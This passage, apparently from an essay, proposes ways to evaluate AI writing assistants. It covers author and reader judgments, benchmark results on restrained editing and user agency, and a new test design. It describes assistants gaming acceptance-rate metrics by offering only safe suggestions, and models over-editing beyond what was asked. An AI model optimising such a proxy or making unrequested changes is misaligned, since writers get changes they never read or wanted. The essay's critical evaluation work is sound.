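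### What only people can judge

A researcher might show the author an assistant's edit and a copyeditor's, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they would send and which sounds more like them. These are separate questions, because someone may want to send the version that sounds less like them. Waiting a week would help, so that the author no longer remembers every phrase of the draft. One author's choice is enough to judge the edits to that draft, but comparing assistants takes many authors. If 60 out of 100 prefer one assistant's edits, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

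Writers need to be asked separately about felt ownership, for example on the seven-point scale that Zhang and colleagues used. A program's measurement can't replace their answers. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* compared writers' ratings of how well a text captured their style with a program's measurement of the same thing. The correlation was 0.244, so the program's scores accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) reproduced the figure to three decimal places, so it isn't an arithmetic error. But the program had only two unaided texts from each writer, so it may have measured their style poorly.

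If voice is an effect on readers, measuring it also requires asking readers. Röttger and colleagues asked strangers, but asking people who know the writer would be a stricter test. A researcher could show the writer's sister two versions, the original with its errors corrected and the assistant's edit, and ask her which one the writer wrote. If she can't tell, the assistant has probably kept whatever she uses to recognize the writer's voice.

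For someone who wants to learn, the most important result is what they write later without help. A college could randomly assign students to one of two assistants for a term, then have everyone write an essay unaided. Markers who don't know which assistant each student used would grade the essays. Such a trial would provide evidence that has been missing from the argument over Brooks's minimalist tutoring. It would be slow and expensive, and its results wouldn't apply to people who aren't trying to learn, such as a tenant who only wants a boiler fixed.

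### Why satisfaction and acceptance mislead

Companies can collect ratings and count accepted suggestions far more easily than run any of these studies. But in Abdulhai and colleagues' study, heavy users thought their essays sounded less like them, yet were as satisfied as people who wrote alone. Naveed and Fain's participants gave lower ratings to the version of an assistant that was most often right. A high rating is useful evidence that people enjoyed the help, but they may not have noticed what they lost by using it.

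The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number offered, so an assistant can raise it by offering only safe ones. Suppose one assistant suggests 20 commas and the writer accepts 18, a rate of 90%. Another asks who "She" is, questions a date and suggests cutting a sentence. The writer answers the first and rejects the other two, a rate of 33%. The second assistant has been more useful, and even its rejected suggestion to cut a sentence may have helped the writer decide to keep it.

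Writers also accept changes they haven't read, especially when the assistant returns a whole new draft and they must either take it or start again. A company that trained its assistant to raise the acceptance rate would be rewarding it for changes that nobody notices. The company would learn more by showing each change separately, recording which ones writers later undo, and asking a sample of those writers why.

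### What existing benchmarks cover

The closest thing to a standard test of restrained editing is BEA-2019, a collection of essays mostly by people learning English. Karpo and Chernodub tested several models on it in 2026. The table shows their results for three models, all given the same detailed prompt, next to Laban and colleagues' scores for how much of a document survived 20 editing tasks.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Document preserved |
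|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 63.9% | 75.1 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.9% | 67.7% | 73.3 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.1% | 68.2% | 72.9 | 80.9% |

With a prompt tuned for Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3, nearly matching the 78.7 of the best specially trained single system, though it missed about a third of the experts' corrections. The score compares edits only with the experts' corrections, and nobody asked the writers what they had meant to write.

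Laban and colleagues' results show why a short test isn't enough. After two tasks, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 91.5% and 91.1% of their documents. After 20, they had preserved 48.3% and 64.1%. Averages can also hide a failure. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tests whether AI systems preserve office files while editing them, and grades each task with both a score and a strict pass or fail. On the first four of its fifty easy tasks, Codex scored 90 out of 100 and failed every time.

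Zhu and colleagues built the best-designed of these tests, although it covers code. They planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short working programs, so they knew the smallest correct repair. In one case GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line bug by deleting five lines and adding 60. Three experienced programmers judged which of two repairs was more faithful to the original, without knowing where either came from, and the edit-distance score matched their majority view 96.9% of the time. Nobody has shown that it would match writers' judgments as well. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly increased the number of successful repairs. That is encouraging, because restraint made the grammar-correcting models miss more errors.

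For respect towards users, the closest benchmark is the one that Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, used to test 25 models on six behaviors. Another AI model grades each answer, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. None of the six is about feedback on writing, but three are relevant:

| Behavior | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
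| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% | 62% to 81% for the four newest models |
| Respecting unusual values | 42.1% | 25.1% for Anthropic's models, the lowest of any developer |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% | 62.0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, 42.9% for GPT-5 |

The second behavior is the closest to respecting a voice. In those tests, a user cares deeply about something odd, such as palindromes, and the model loses points for steering them towards money or another conventional benefit. A writer who insists on the spelling "definately" is in a similar position.

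The first behavior, asking when a request leaves out crucial information, is a doubtful guide for writing assistants. The benchmark rewards it, but someone with a two-line email would often rather have a sensible guess. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may feel this way, and they advise against treating the scores as a leaderboard. People also disagree about what counts as good behavior. When 468 people graded some of the same answers, the AI grader agreed more with their average than they did with one another.

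### A test for writing assistants

A better test could plant errors in drafts, as Zhu and colleagues did, but also involve the people who wrote them. Researchers would use perhaps 100 unpublished drafts, since models may have seen published ones in training. Each author would first correct the draft with a copyeditor, then mark a few deliberate oddities, such as a fragment, a dialect form or a misspelling like Desh's, and explain them in a note that the assistant doesn't see. Researchers would then plant eight errors in most of the drafts and none in the rest, because a good assistant should leave a clean draft alone. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so some drafts should keep the author's own mistakes.

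Every draft should also contain one serious problem that the instructions don't mention, such as two different dates for the same funeral. Otherwise an assistant could avoid giving unwanted advice by never volunteering anything.

The assistant would receive each draft in several separate conversations, each with different instructions, because a change that is right under one set of instructions can be wrong under another.

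| Instruction | What counts as an unrequested change |
|---|---|
| "Fix the mistakes" | Anything except correcting an error |
| "Make this flow" | Adding, dropping or altering a claim |
| "Make it professional, but keep the joke" | Altering the joke or a claim |
| "What do you think?" | Any change to the text |

Two copyeditors would edit the same drafts under the same instructions, also without seeing the authors' notes. If the assistant or a copyeditor asks a question, the researchers would reply with the author's answer. The copyeditors will remove some deliberate oddities too, because nobody can always tell a joke from a mistake. If they remove 10% and the assistant removes 12%, the assistant is doing about as well as a professional, but if it removes 60%, the difficulty of the drafts doesn't explain the gap.

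The results need at least three separate scores:

- missed errors = errors left in the text ÷ errors in the draft
- unrequested changes = changes outside the instruction per 100 words, counting each decision once
- unwanted advice = volunteered comments that the author would rather not have had ÷ drafts

The researchers should list lost oddities and altered claims separately within the second score, and record how often the assistant mentioned the serious problem. Combining everything into one number would hide whether an assistant suits a particular kind of writing. An assistant that catches almost every error but removes 40% of the oddities might be fine for an insurance claim but terrible for a memoir.

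Some conversations should continue for several rounds. The author rejects a correction, asks for a shorter introduction, then asks for another spelling check. The assistant fails if it brings back the rejected correction.

At the end, each author would choose between the assistant's version and a copyeditor's without knowing which is which. If authors keep choosing the copyeditor's even when the two versions score the same, the scores are missing something, and the researchers should ask the authors what it is.
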